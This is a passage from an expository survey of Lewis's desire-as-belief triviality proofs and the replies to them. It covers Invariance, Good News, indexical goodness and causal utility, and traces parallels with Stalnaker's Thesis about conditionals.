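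### Whatever is not good must be the case

Russell and Hawthorne derive an absurd conclusion from the thesis with a single update. V(A) depends only on the possibilities in which A is true. Learning "A or B" excludes none of those possibilities, whatever B is, so it can't change V(A) or, according to the thesis, P(good-A). But if B is good-A, learning "A or B" excludes only the cases in which A is neither true nor good, and that raises P(good-A) unless those cases already had probability zero. The thesis therefore implies that they always had probability zero.

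This means that anyone who gives some credence to A and some to its goodness must be certain that if A is not good, A is true. If you think it might rain tomorrow and that rain might be good, you must be certain that if rain would not be good, it will rain. Russell and Hawthorne call this the Pessimistic Conclusion: "whatever is not good, must be the case". Their argument still relies on Invariance, because they define updating so that V(A) stays the same after learning A and after learning "A or B".

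They also think Lewis's equation was an odd target because, as the case of Ann and Bob showed, it conflates how likely a thing is to be good with how good it might be. If a sealed box very probably contains a pair of socks but has a small chance of containing a deadly python, getting the box would probably be good, but you should not want it. They therefore look for principles about value that avoid this confusion, and find that several of them also fail.

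### Good news and exact values

According to one such principle, Good News, once you learn that A is good, you should find A more desirable than a trivial truth, such as that two and two make four, unless you have ruled A out. The principle doesn't specify how desirable A should be, so credences and desirabilities no longer need a common scale.

To see how Good News fails, suppose you know you have won a holiday and then learn that winning it is good. By Good News, the proposition that you won should now be more desirable to you than a trivial truth. But because you already know you won, supposing it changes nothing. Its desirability is therefore how good you expect things to be anyway, which is also the desirability of a trivial truth. Russell and Hawthorne sum up this idea as "no news is not good news". The only way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that you could ever be in this position,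 so Good News implies that what is good can't be true.

The principle still fails if we restrict it to people who do not yet know whether A is true. Suppose you have lost your memory and learn that either you are poor and have won a holiday or you are rich and have not. You also learn that winning a holiday is good for rich and poor alike. The news that you won would still be bad, because it would mean that you are poor. The restricted principle fails here because V measures what a proposition is a sign of as well as the good it does.

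Another principle, Exact Value, uses numbers but keeps them separate from probabilities. If you learn that the value of A is x, then A's desirability for you should be x, again unless you have ruled A out. Suppose you learn that Box A contains $10, that Box B contains $20, and that both boxes are yours. By Exact Value, having Box A should have desirability 10 and having Box B should have desirability 20. But you are certain that you have both, so each must be as desirable as a trivial truth, and therefore as desirable as the other. It would follow that nobody can own a box worth $10 and a box worth $20 at once.

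If money is all that matters to you, the desirability of each proposition in this situation is 30. V(Box A is yours) measures how good things are overall if you have Box A, which includes the other $20 once you know that Box B is also yours. The principle fails because we naturally take "the value of Box A" to mean what the box adds. A defender of the connection between belief and desire could reasonably reply that Jeffrey's V is the wrong measure of desire for this purpose. The collapse shows only that V does not match beliefs about value in this sense.

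### What the updates have to be like

These last two proofs use very little of the theory of probability. Russell and Hawthorne write S for any reasonable state of mind and S[A] for the state that results from updating it with A. They then assume only two rules, both of which conditionalization obeys:

- Commutativity: S[A][B] = S[B][A]. The order of updates does not matter.
- Idempotence: S[A][A] = S[A]. Repeating an update changes nothing.

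In the holiday example, you learned that you had won and then that winning was good. By Commutativity, updating again on the fact that you won has the same effect as doing so immediately after you first learned it. By Idempotence, that has no effect. You are as certain that you won as you were before, so Good News fails.

Other methods of updating may obey these rules too. If learning a claim means crossing out the possibilities in which it is false, the order of crossing out makes no difference, and learning the same claim again crosses out nothing more. The proofs therefore apply even to someone whose beliefs have no numerical degrees. They also don't use "and", "or" or "not" to build more complex claims from the claim that A is good. The proof against Lewis's own thesis does need such a combination, for instance "A or good-A". A philosopher who thinks that goodness claims express attitudes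 and cannot enter such combinations could resist that proof on those grounds, but not the proofs against Good News or Exact Value.

### The probability of a conditional

Lewis had proved a similar result in 1976 about sentences with "if". It concerns a principle named after the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. According to Stalnaker's Thesis, a reasonable person's credence in "if A, B" equals her credence in B given A:

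P(if A, B) = P(B given A), whenever P(A) is greater than 0

This is very plausible. To decide how likely it is that White wins if White castles, the chess reader would work out the share of games with White castling that White wins. Her answer would be 0.60.

Russell and Hawthorne give a short proof that Stalnaker's Thesis cannot hold in every reasonable state of mind. Suppose the reader learns that White did not win. White may still have castled, but the reader's credence in a White win given castling is now 0. By Stalnaker's Thesis, her credence in "if White castles, White wins" must also be 0. By conditionalization, her credence in this conditional given that White does not win was therefore already 0 before she learned the result. So the conditional implies that White wins.

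That is absurd, since someone can learn that White wins if White castles and still wonder whether White castled or won. It also contradicts the reader's credences. If the conditional implies that White wins, its probability can't exceed the 0.50 she gives to a White win, but Stalnaker's Thesis sets the conditional's probability at 0.60.

The same method defeats the seemingly plausible principle that if you suppose it will probably rain, you should be more confident of rain than of no rain. Once you suppose that it will not rain, no further supposition can make you more confident of rain than of no rain, so by the principle you must rule out that it will probably rain. It follows that "it will probably rain" guarantees rain. An analogous principle for "might" implies that whatever might happen will happen.

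### The parallel between the two debates

Lewis himself noticed in 1988 how close his result about desire was to the debate about conditionals, as Williams mentions. Campbell's objection to the proof brings them closer still. Let H be the proposition that things turn out well, which for the chess reader means that White wins. That it would be good for things to turn out well is trivially true, so by the desire-as-belief thesis V(H) = 1, and by similar reasoning V(not-H) = 0. Jeffrey's averaging rule then makes the desirability of any proposition A equal to P(H given A). Since V(A) is also supposed to equal P(good-A), it follows that

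P(good-A) = P(H given A)

The proposition good-A must therefore satisfy the same condition that Stalnaker's Thesis places on "if A, H". When A is White's castling and H is White's winning, the obvious candidate for good-A is "if White castles, White wins".

Campbell concludes that Lewis was wrong to treat A and good-A as two independent propositions that divide the possibilities into four cells. If good-A is in effect already conditional on A, then learning A can't change its probability, and Independence can never fail. He expects Lewis to answer that the 1976 theorem rules out any proposition that behaves this way. He replies that this would be a different argument, and that the theorem is controversial. The argument would be different, but it would refute the same thesis, because Lewis's equation requires good-A to be a proposition. If it is one, it is true or false in each possibility,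 just as A is, and the four-cell calculation applies to it. To avoid this result, Campbell would have to say what good-A is if it isn't an ordinary proposition.

Hájek argues that the debates about conditionals and desire have much more in common than Lewis's two theorems. Both theses require the credence in one fixed proposition to always match a quantity calculated on the supposition that A is true. This quantity is P(B given A) for conditionals and V(A) for desire. Lewis used redistributions of credence to refute both theses except in trivial cases, and others added further negative results. Defenders have also made similar replies. In 1976 Bas van Fraassen suggested that the proposition a conditional expresses varies with the state of mind of the person who uses it, and Hájek and Pettit later suggested something similar about good-A.

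Another shared reply is that the sentences are neither true nor false. Ernest Adams took this view of conditionals, and expressivists in ethics take a similar view of judgements about what is good. Lewis saw that denying truth values would not be enough, since his theorem about conditionals concerned their probability, not their truth. He suggested that a defender of Stalnaker's Thesis could also refuse to join conditionals to other sentences with "and", or limit the rule for adding probabilities. Russell and Hawthorne answer that neither change would block their short proof, which does not join the conditional to anything or add any probabilities.

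The parallel is incomplete. Some later arguments against Stalnaker's Thesis concern a single moment and do not involve updating. According to Russell and Hawthorne, these arguments generally have no obvious counterpart for principles about value.

Russell and Hawthorne think the best hope of keeping the original principles in either debate is to give up Commutativity. They describe how you could treat "A is better than B" as a test of your present state of mind, instead of crossing out possibilities in which it is false. If A is more desirable to you than B, you pass and nothing changes. Otherwise you fail and have no coherent state of mind left.

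Suppose you think three possibilities are equally likely, with values of 5, 10 and 15. A is true only in the possibility worth 10, and B is true in the other two. Both have a desirability of 10, so you fail the test. But if you first learn something that rules out the possibility worth 15, the desirability of B drops to 5 and you pass. The result now depends on the order of the updates, so the proof no longer works. The drawback is that claims about value no longer pick out a fixed set of possibilities, as the propositions in Lewis's thesis do. Russell and Hawthorne do not present this as a realistic account of how people judge value, and they leave open whether accepting it is better than abandoning the principles.

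## Whether learning that something is true changes how much one wants it

Lewis's proofs against the desire-as-belief thesis rely on Invariance, the premise that learning A does not change the desirability of A. Lewis defended this premise in 1988, but Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that it is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis was using. Both are partly right, because decision theorists can measure desire in more than one way. The important question for the thesis is whether it does any better without Invariance.

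### Goodness built into each possibility

Learning A doesn't change the weights in Jeffrey's formula, since P(S given A) is the same before and after for each specific way S for A to be true. So if V(A) changes, the value of at least one S must have changed. Lewis therefore only had to show that the value of a fully specific possibility never changes.

Lewis's possibilities include a complete hypothesis about what is good, as well as ordinary facts such as who gets the job and how the department fares afterwards. To evaluate one of them, he wrote, we "just follow the built-in hypothesis", whatever we ourselves believe about the good. If a possibility included only the ordinary facts, someone who changed her mind about what matters in a colleague might also change her mind about how good that possibility would be.

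Lewis asks how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He answers that it would be good, and he values this possibility highly. He doesn't believe that pain is good, but this only makes him think the possibility is very unlikely, and doesn't change how much he values it.

Lewis is reasoning on his opponent's terms here. His answer would otherwise be strange for a Humean, who could expect to go on dreading pain whatever he supposed about its goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson call the rule behind the answer the Principal Moral Principle: given that A is good to a certain degree, the desirability of A is that degree. They are willing to grant the rule but still reject Invariance.

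A Humean can defend Invariance without any hypothesis about goodness. Bradley and List note that on the standard picture, desires for fully specific possibilities don't depend on beliefs. For example, someone who cares only about money assigns a value of 100 to a possibility in which she has $100, however likely she thinks it is.

### Wanting what you already have

The argument against Invariance begins with a trivial truth, such as that two and two make four. Call it T. Since any proposition B is either true or false, Jeffrey's formula gives

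V(T) = P(B) × V(B) + P(not-B) × V(not-B)

As P(B) approaches 1, P(not-B) approaches 0 and the last term disappears. V(B) and V(T) therefore get closer together, and they are equal once you are certain of B. This follows from the averaging rule alone. At least one of the two values must have changed, and if V(B) changed, Invariance is false.

Jeffrey held V(T) constant, usually at zero. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, because a trivial truth is never news. He concluded that someone who believes a proposition "cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson mention a precedent in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that we desire only what we do not have. Yet according to Stefánsson, both Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. If so, Jeffrey's views conflicted with each other.

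Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate the constant tautology with the prospect of surviving the day. If you are almost certain that you will survive, hearing that you will is hardly exciting, but hearing that you won't would be devastating. To put numbers on this, suppose that surviving is worth 100 and dying is worth 0. If we keep the trivial truth at zero, the desirability of each piece of news is its value minus what you already expected:

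| Credence that you will survive | Desirability of surviving | Desirability of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +50 | −50 |
| 0.90 | +10 | −90 |
| 0.99 | +1 | −99 |
| 1.00 | 0 | undefined |

Economists often measure how much a person wants something by what she would give up to get it. This measure also violates Invariance. You might pay a great deal for a medicine that would save your life, but nothing if you learned that you were going to survive anyway.

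But it would be odd to conclude that people who are sure of surviving don't want to live. In each of the first three rows of the table, surviving is 100 better than dying. *A Puzzle About Desire* proposes a "contrastive" conception of desire that fits this thought, in which to desire something is to prefer how things would be if it were true to how they would be if it were false. A desire of this kind doesn't have to fade as you become more confident of getting what you want. The paper presents this conception as promising but too undeveloped to be a definitive solution to its own puzzle, which is about wishful thinking.

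### Levels and differences

In the two-box example, Box B had a desirability of 80 and a trivial truth had 65. When you learn that Box B is yours, the trivial truth rises to 80 and Box B stays at 80, as Invariance requires. Russell and Hawthorne define updating this way. If we instead fix the trivial truth at zero, we subtract 65 from each figure at the start, so Box B starts at 15. After you learn that Box B is yours, we subtract 80, so Box B falls to 0.

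The first method measures the value you expect if a proposition is true. The second subtracts the value you expected anyway, much as engineers measure an action's advantage by how much it raises the probability of success. Money matters to you equally on both methods, and they always rank the available prospects in the same order.

We can't determine which method is correct from a person's preferences at a given moment, because different value functions can represent the same preferences, as Hájek and Pettit note. Invariance compares numbers from two moments, so whether it holds depends on how we match the scales. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Invariance fails in Jeffrey's theory because of how the theory sets its scale. They still prefer that scale because it fits the usual interpretations of desirability as the value of news or of a difference made.

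Invariance can also fail for reasons other than the choice of scale. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that it fails for the utility U that causal decision theorists use to rank acts. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you are initially 50% confident that the closed box contains $1,000,000. Your choice can't affect what is there, so the utility of taking both boxes is 0.50 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000. If you then learn that you will take both, your confidence should fall to 1%, because the predictor is right 99% of the time. The utility of taking both then falls to 11,000. You value each amount of money as before, but you have learned something about what the closed box contains. Jeffrey's V, measured as a level, is 11,000 both before and after, because it is already calculated using the choice as evidence.

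### Whether dropping Invariance saves the thesis

If the desirability of a trivial truth is constant, one step of Lewis's 1996 proof fails, but the thesis then has a strange consequence. Suppose the constant is 0.5. Once you are certain that you have survived the day, the desirability of having survived is also 0.5, so the thesis implies that you should be only 50% confident that it is good that you survived. You should also be 50% confident that anything else you come to know is good, including that you won a prize or that you lost a friend.

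Bradley and Stefánsson expect ethical objectivists to be uncomfortable with this, because it makes beliefs about how good something is depend on how probable it is. They reply that only the numbers change. An objectivist can hold that the order of possibilities from worst to best is fixed, and treat desirabilities as a way of representing that order, just as lengths and temperatures represent comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than". An objectivist who takes the numbers to be basic would reject this answer, but would have to explain where the numbers come from and how anyone could measure them.

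The reply explains why a degree of desire might change when the goodness of things hasn't, but not how the credence in a fixed proposition could always change by the same amount. Suppose you learn both that you have survived and that surviving is good. Your credence that surviving is good is now 1, so by the thesis the desirability of surviving is also 1. Since you are certain that you survived, the desirability of a trivial truth is 1 too. If you had instead learned that you had survived and that surviving was not good, the same reasoning would make the desirability of a trivial truth 0. But it was supposed to be constant, so it can't depend on which of these you learn.

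The thesis therefore fails again, unless you had already ruled out one of the two discoveries. This resembles Russell and Hawthorne's argument against Good News, and it relies on the constant tautology where Lewis relied on Invariance. So whichever way we measure desirability, good-A can't be a single fixed proposition. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that changing the measure isn't enough, and the versions of the thesis they go on to defend allow the content of propositions about goodness to vary as a person learns.

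### Possibilities that evaluate themselves

Bradley and Stefánsson also have to answer Lewis's defence of Invariance, because if it succeeded, anti-Humeans would have to accept Invariance whatever Jeffrey thought about trivial truths. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the defence requires more propositions about goodness than an anti-Humean has to accept.

If a possibility in which you are in pain has a value that is immune to changes in your beliefs, it must include an answer to whether being in pain is good. If the answer is that pain is good, you could still change your mind about whether it is good that pain is good, so the possibility must answer that question too, and the next one. In the end there must be a proposition that evaluates itself, which Bradley and Stefánsson call MAX. It lists everything that is the case and everything that would be good, including that it would be good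 if MAX were the case.

Propositions that refer to themselves have caused trouble elsewhere in philosophy, and Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason for an anti-Humean to accept this one. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that "it would be good if it were good that it rained" expresses a proposition.

This shows that an anti-Humean can consistently reject Lewis's argument, but not that the value of a fully specific possibility ever changes. Lewis could reply that once we know all the ordinary facts and how good each of them is, asking whether their being good is itself good adds nothing, so the series of questions would stop after the first. To answer him, an anti-Humean would need an example of someone who has settled all the facts and how good they are, but still changes her mind about the value of the whole.

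Bradley and List give the example of a decathlon. The ordinary facts are each athlete's times, heights and distances, and the evaluative facts determine how much each result counts towards being a good athlete. If you are a good high-jumper and a poor sprinter, you will prefer possibilities in which jumping counts for more. But if you suppose that you will do unexpectedly well in the 100 metres, you might prefer possibilities in which sprinting counts for more. Bradley and List conclude that our evaluations of possibilities can change with our beliefs about how we are likely to perform.

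However, "jumping counts for more" in the example isn't a fully specific possibility. It covers cases in which you sprint well and cases in which you sprint badly, and its desirability changes because the probabilities of these cases change. A possibility that specifies both your results and how much each one counts can stay exactly as good as it was before. Invariance also concerns only the desirability of what you learn, whereas here you suppose something about your sprinting and your attitude to the importance of jumping changes.

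### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List also defend the thesis in a way that keeps Invariance. They represent each possible world as a pair. One member is a factual state, which includes all the physical facts, and the other is an evaluative state, which includes all the facts about what is good or what ought to be done. They then assume that the two are independent:

P(factual state and evaluative state) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state)

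As an illustration, suppose that only Meane and Neiss can get the job, and treat each of these outcomes as a complete factual state. Hiring Meane would be good if philosophical ability matters most, and hiring Neiss would be good if being a pleasant colleague matters most. Your credences are:

| | Ability matters most | Pleasantness matters most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
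| Neiss gets the job | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Your credence that hiring Meane would be good is 0.60, so according to the thesis you desire it to degree 0.60. If you hear that Meane got the job, you discard the bottom row, and your credence that hiring Meane was good is 0.42 / 0.70, which is still 0.60. The thesis and Invariance both hold, even though you were initially unsure who would get the job and what matters. They still hold after any number of purely factual discoveries.

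The secretary's remark that either Meane got the job or hiring Meane would have been good would upset this arrangement. It removes the bottom right cell and raises your credence that hiring Meane would be good to 0.60 / 0.88, or about 0.68, but your credence in that claim given that Meane got the job remains 0.60. Bradley and List exclude such remarks because the remarks are partly about values. They don't claim that facts and values can always be separated. Lewis had said that the thesis contradicts itself in all but trivial cases, so one coherent, nontrivial case is enough to answer him.

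In many ethical theories, the facts determine what is good, so two worlds with the same factual state can't have different evaluative states. Bradley and List reply that credences concern what might be true for all a person knows. Someone who doesn't know which ethical theory is correct has to consider several evaluative states for the same facts.

Independence also allows for some discoveries that seem to change our beliefs about value. If you learn that a medicine has painful side effects, taking it looks worse. In the construction, this discovery makes the factual states with side effects more probable, but your view of how bad pain is stays the same. Testimony about value is a more serious problem, because nobody whose credences fit the construction could learn anything about value from advice. Suppose a colleague whose judgement you trust tells you that ability matters most. That she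 said so is an ordinary fact, so learning it cannot make you more confident that she is right.

Bradley and Stefánsson cite the construction as proof that the thesis doesn't require propositions that evaluate themselves, since only purely factual propositions have corresponding propositions about their goodness. However, if the two kinds of state are independent, the construction conflicts with their view that the desirability of a trivial truth is constant. After you learn that Meane got the job, hiring Meane still has a desirability of 0.60, so the trivial truth must too. If you had learned that Neiss got it, the trivial truth would have had the same desirability as hiring Neiss, 0.40. An anti-Humean can answer Lewis by assuming either that the states are independent or that the desirability of a trivial truth is constant, but she can't assume both unless she finds all outcomes equally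 desirable.

### Things that can come about in more than one way

The construction works for complete factual states, but most of what people want could come about in many ways. Suppose that p and q are two complete factual states that exclude each other and are equally likely. The desirability of p is 0.2 and that of q is 0.8, so Jeffrey's formula gives "p or q" a desirability of 0.5. You then make a factual discovery after which p is nine times as likely as q. The desirability of "p or q" falls to

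0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

According to the thesis, your credence that "p or q" would be good should also fall from 0.5 to 0.26. But if that belief is purely evaluative, no factual discovery can change it, so your credence stays at 0.5. The thesis fails for "p or q", as it would for any other proposition whose specific cases differ in value and can change in relative likelihood.

Bradley and List allow that the proposition that "p or q" is good might be partly factual, so your credence in it could change when you learn facts. But unless you are certain that p or q is true, that credence would not in general change as the desirability of "p or q" does. As in Lewis's first proof, the credence in a fixed proposition changes linearly with the probabilities of the factual states, while the desirability of "p or q" is a ratio of two linear functions of those probabilities.

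In a footnote, Bradley and List therefore call the thesis least objectionable when it is restricted to fully specific factual propositions. Desires for other things may then differ from beliefs about their goodness. This is a large concession, because the things people want, such as rain, a job or a friend's survival, are never fully specific. But it doesn't prove Hume right. The desire for rain would still be an average of credences about how good each specific kind of rainy day would be, weighted by how likely each is given rain. A person's beliefs about facts and values would together determine everything she wanted.

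Bradley and List identified three conflicting claims. Humeans drop the claim that desire always equals belief in desirability. Those who accept the construction drop the claim that truth and desirability are sometimes correlated, at least for the propositions it covers. Other defenders of the thesis accept the correlations and drop Invariance. Bradley and List say that Lewis's argument is valid only where it is unsound, because Invariance stops being plausible as soon as there are correlations. The decathlon example doesn't establish this, and the constant tautology gives a reason to drop Invariance that is unrelated to correlations.

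### Whether good-A can already be conditional on A

Campbell grants Invariance but disputes the assumption that A and good-A are logically independent, which allows all four cells of the table to have some probability. He argues, as the comparison with conditionals showed, that if the thesis is true, P(good-A) must equal P(H given A), where H is the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Learning A could then never change P(good-A).

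On the way to this result, Campbell derives V(T) = P(H) and then conditionalizes both sides on A, which he takes to give V(A) = P(H given A). This step relies on Invariance to keep V(A) the same after conditionalizing on A, so critics who reject Invariance can't adopt the argument as it stands. His starting point, that H would trivially be good and so V(H) = 1, is also open to doubt. If Ann is saved and Bob drowns, a good state of affairs obtains, but it isn't trivial that things have gone as well as they could. The argument works only if H means that things turn out well overall.

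Even with that reading, the argument doesn't refute Lewis's proof. Campbell accuses Lewis of begging the question by assuming something inconsistent with the thesis, but Lewis aimed to show that the thesis is inconsistent with other things we have reason to accept. Lewis also agrees that, if the thesis is true, learning A can't change P(good-A), a condition called Independence. The proof goes on to show that no proposition can satisfy Independence after every update, so Campbell would need to describe one that can.

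The chess reader's credences show how hard this is. Let A be the proposition that White castles and H the proposition that White wins. P(H given A) is 0.60, so P(good-A) must also be 0.60. If the reader learns both that White castles and how the game ends, P(good-A) must become 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. So among the possibilities in which White castles, good-A must be true in exactly those in which White wins. The probability that White castles and wins is 0.36, so the remaining 0.24 must come from possibilities in which White doesn't castle, which have a total probability of 0.40.

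Now suppose she learns that White did not castle without winning. This removes possibilities with a total probability of 0.24, leaving 0.76. She is now certain that White won if White castled, in the sense that P(H given A) is 1. But P(good-A) is only 0.60 / 0.76, or about 0.79. The two would match only if good-A became true in the possibilities without castling where it used to be false. A proposition in Lewis's sense can't change in this way. A defender of the thesis also can't dismiss this evidence as partly about values, because it concerns only a move and a result.

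Lewis's 1976 theorem about conditionals would also rule out the kind of proposition Campbell needs, but Campbell says in a note that he believes the theorem is mistaken and will argue for this elsewhere. Campbell's diagram shows the credence in good-A as the proportion of the A region that overlaps with H, and good-A has no region of its own. The diagram accurately represents a conditional credence, but Lewis's thesis is about the credence in a proposition.

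## Goodness that varies with the believer, and causal desire

The proofs show that no single proposition has a credence that matches the desirability of A in every rational state of mind. They don't rule out a different matching proposition for each state of mind, and Hájek and Pettit defend a version of the desire-as-belief thesis that relies on this possibility.

### One proposition for each state of mind

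Lewis's thesis requires that, for each A, the same proposition good-A satisfy the equation for every rational agent. Hájek and Pettit let good-A differ between agents, so each agent needs only some proposition that satisfies the equation for each A. This is a weaker claim, just as "every door has a key that opens it" is weaker than "one key opens every door". Hájek and Pettit call their version indexical because "good", like "I", refers to different things depending on who uses it.

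Every proof against Lewis's thesis keeps good-A fixed while credences change. When the secretary told you that either Meane got the job or hiring Meane would have been good, your credence that hiring Meane would be good rose from 1/2 to 2/3, but the desirability of Meane's appointment stayed at 1/2. In the indexical version, 2/3 is your new credence in the proposition that "hiring Meane would be good" expressed before the remark. The same words may now express a different proposition, with a credence of 1/2, in which case the equation still holds. Lewis (1986) accepts the corresponding point about conditionals in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, where he says that his arguments leave "unscathed" an interpretation of "if" that varies with the believer's probabilities.

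A suitable proposition may not always exist. After the secretary's remark, three equally likely cells remain. If you make no finer distinctions, all your credences are 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no proposition can match a degree of desire of 1/2. Hájek and Pettit expect that any human has only finitely many different credences, so some degrees of desire might have no match. They suggest limiting the thesis to agents whose credences take every value from 0 to 1.

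Lewis thought the task too easy for those agents, and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". A proposition can have the right credence and have nothing to do with goodness. If you desire Meane's appointment to degree 1/2, for example, the proposition that a fair coin will land heads satisfies the equation. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy victory is still a victory, and that the debate was originally about whether beliefs and desires are necessarily connected, not about objective goodness. They also find several theories in ethics that give "good" or "right" a varying content for independent reasons.

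### Ethical theories that already work this way

G. E. Moore used the name subjectivism for the theory that someone who calls a prospect good is saying that she approves of it. James Dreier proposed in 1990 that she is saying it meets the relevant standards, which may be her own. In both theories, "hiring Meane would be good" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. Hájek and Pettit argue that expressivists are committed to something very similar. If people use "good" to express approval, they presumably call something good when they believe that they approve of it.

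Rightness may also vary with the believer. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that promises to do the most good. If this means the most good that the agent should expect, what is right depends on her credences. For example, two hikers with different maps may each be right to take a different path to an injured friend. Goodness can still be objective, since both hikers are trying to bring about the same good. A consequentialist could also let goodness depend on what the agent believes to be good, but Hájek and Pettit find this less plausible, because people can be wrong about what is good.

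Credences also matter in theories that put duties before consequences. Someone who must keep her promises whatever the results can only keep the ones she remembers, and a duty never to harm others still requires judging how likely each act is to harm them.

Hájek and Pettit compare "right" with "rational". In Bayesian decision theory, the rational option maximises the agent's own expected utility, so it clearly depends on the agent. They think this comparison makes their proposal less strange, but they concede that the proposal may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view. Hume surely meant that desires are distinct from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on our desires, and a belief about what you approve of isn't about such a world. An anti-Humean who adopts the subjectivist version therefore keeps the equation but gives up much of what made it controversial.

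Avoiding the proofs also does not show that the equation holds. Suppose that the desirability of Meane's appointment is 0.6 for you, and you know that you approve of it. If "good" means that you approve, your credence that the appointment would be good is 1, not 0.6. To have a credence of 0.6, you would have to be unsure of your own attitude. The consequentialist version allows for more doubt, because you could know your own attitudes perfectly and still be unsure how good the outcomes are. But your credence that an act is right does not measure how much good the act would do. If you are certain that one option is slightly better than the rest, your credence that it is right is 1, even if you hardly care which one you take.

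The case of Ann and Bob raises the same difficulty, and letting the content of "good" change when people learn doesn't help, because nobody in the case learns anything. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore reject the indexical version with only two levels of goodness, but agree that what claims about goodness express must vary. In their example, you think it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election, but then you hear the party's leader set out its policies and view a win more favourably. The possibilities in which the party wins are the same, but you now place them at a higher level of goodness. The claim that the world is good to that level is therefore true in more possibilities than it was before.

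### Whether two people can still disagree

Suppose you say hiring Meane would be good and a colleague says it would not. If each of you is describing your own attitude, you can both be right. Lewis had objected to van Fraassen's account of conditionals on these grounds: "how are disagreements about a conditional possible, or changes of mind?"

Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume their minds work alike. If you and your colleague still differ, one of you has probably been misinformed or reasoned badly, so you have something to discuss. They find this reply especially plausible for "right". If two people value the same things but have different credences, at least one may lack information that both would treat as relevant.

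The reply explains why you and your colleague should keep talking, but not how one of you could be denying what the other asserts. It also helps less with changes of mind. If you called hiring Meane good last year and deny it today, both statements can be true, so you have nothing to take back.

### Not knowing one's own state of mind

Russell and Hawthorne raise a difficulty for people who can't always tell what state of mind they are in. It concerns a variant of their principle Exact Value. The variant says that if you learn that the value of A *for you in your present state* is x, then A should have desirability x for you. The original principle led to the absurd result that nobody can own a $10 box and a $20 box at once. The variant avoids this result because, once you are certain that you own both boxes, you can work out that owning one is as desirable for you as owning the other, and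 so rule out that their values for you are 10 and 20.

The new principle fails in another case. You are looking at either a genuine Rembrandt, worth 15, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. If it is genuine, you can rule out that it is a forgery, so its value for you is 15. If it is a forgery, you can't rule out that it is genuine and you consider both possibilities equally likely, so its value for you is 10. It is in fact a forgery, but you can't tell, so you don't know whether its value for you is 10 or 15. If you then learn, correctly, that the value is 10, you can infer that the painting is a forgery, because the value would have been 15 if it were genuine. Learning the value therefore changes it from 10 to 5.

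Someone could deny that such cases are possible by holding that people always know their own state of mind. For a subjectivist, this makes the earlier problem worse, because people's credence that they approve of something would always be 0 or 1, and the equation would then allow no desires in between. Russell and Hawthorne add that the new principle is less appealing than the old one, since it isn't obvious why learning what value you used to give something should oblige you to keep giving it that value.

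### Measuring desire by causal utility

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek suggest that an anti-Humean could escape the triviality results by adopting a version of causal decision theory. As Williams reports it, the proposal measures desire by causal utility U instead of Jeffrey's V, so the thesis becomes U(A) = P(good-A).

U weights each outcome by how likely it would be if A were the case, which can differ from how likely it is given that A is the case. For example, given that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived.

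Lewis used U to choose acts but V to measure desire, and Byrne and Hájek object to separating the two. It seems odd that someone could want A, all things considered, and be able to bring it about, yet rationally bring about the opposite. Williams finds this objection forceful but also sees the appeal of Lewis's view. If you woke the morning after facing Newcomb's problem with no memory of your choice, and cared only about money, you would probably hope you had taken one box.

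The change blocks the step in Lewis's proof that uses Invariance to derive Independence. Invariance fails for U, as the utility of taking both boxes showed.

### Rebuilding the proof

Williams repairs the proof by changing the update. Write P(X supposing A) for your credence in X on the counterfactual supposition that A is true. Supposing A a second time adds nothing, so if you adopted all the credences you have on that supposition, U(A) would stay the same. If the thesis holds both before and after this change, then

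P(good-A supposing A) = P(good-A)

This is a causal counterpart of Independence. To refute it, Williams needs to say more about how counterfactual supposition works, and causal decision theorists have several accounts of it.

One account uses chances, which are objective probabilities, such as the 1/2 chance that a fair coin will land heads. Your credence in X supposing A is then your best estimate of the chance of X given A:

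P(X supposing A) = the sum, over all values x, of x × P(the chance of X given A is x)

If someone knows all the chances, her credences match them, so the chance of good-A given A must equal the chance of good-A. Suppose the four cells in the table for Meane each have a known chance of 1/4. Both chances are then 1/2. If events rule out the cell where Meane doesn't get the job and wouldn't be a good choice, the chance that hiring Meane would be good rises to 2/3, but the chance of this given that Meane gets the job stays at 1/2, so Lewis's contradiction returns. Williams assumes that the chances could change in this way. An anti-Humean might object that basic truths about value don't have chances, but whether it would be good to hire Meane also depends on ordinary facts that do.

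Another account uses hypotheses about what depends causally on what you do. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one in which the closed box holds the million and one in which it is empty. If K stands for any of these hypotheses, then

P(X supposing A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × P(X given A and K)

For someone who is certain which hypothesis is true, the right-hand side is P(X given A), so U and V are equal. If you have looked inside the closed box and seen the million, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 to you on either measure, both before and after you learn that you will do it. Lewis's original proof therefore applies unchanged to such a person. The thesis is supposed to hold for every rational agent, and an anti-Humean would struggle to justify excluding people because they know what their acts would cause.

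### The version that survives

A third account of counterfactual supposition, called imaging, does allow a consistent thesis. Collins presents it as the causal theory's alternative to conditionalization. Conditionalizing on A discards every possibility in which A is false and rescales the rest, whereas imaging on A moves the probability of each of those possibilities to the most similar possibility in which A is true. Williams reads good-A as the counterfactual conditional "if A were the case, G would be", which on Stalnaker's account is true when G holds in the most similar possibility in which A is true. Imaging on A doesn't change the probability of this conditional, because "if A were the case, then if A were the case, G would be" is equivalent to it.

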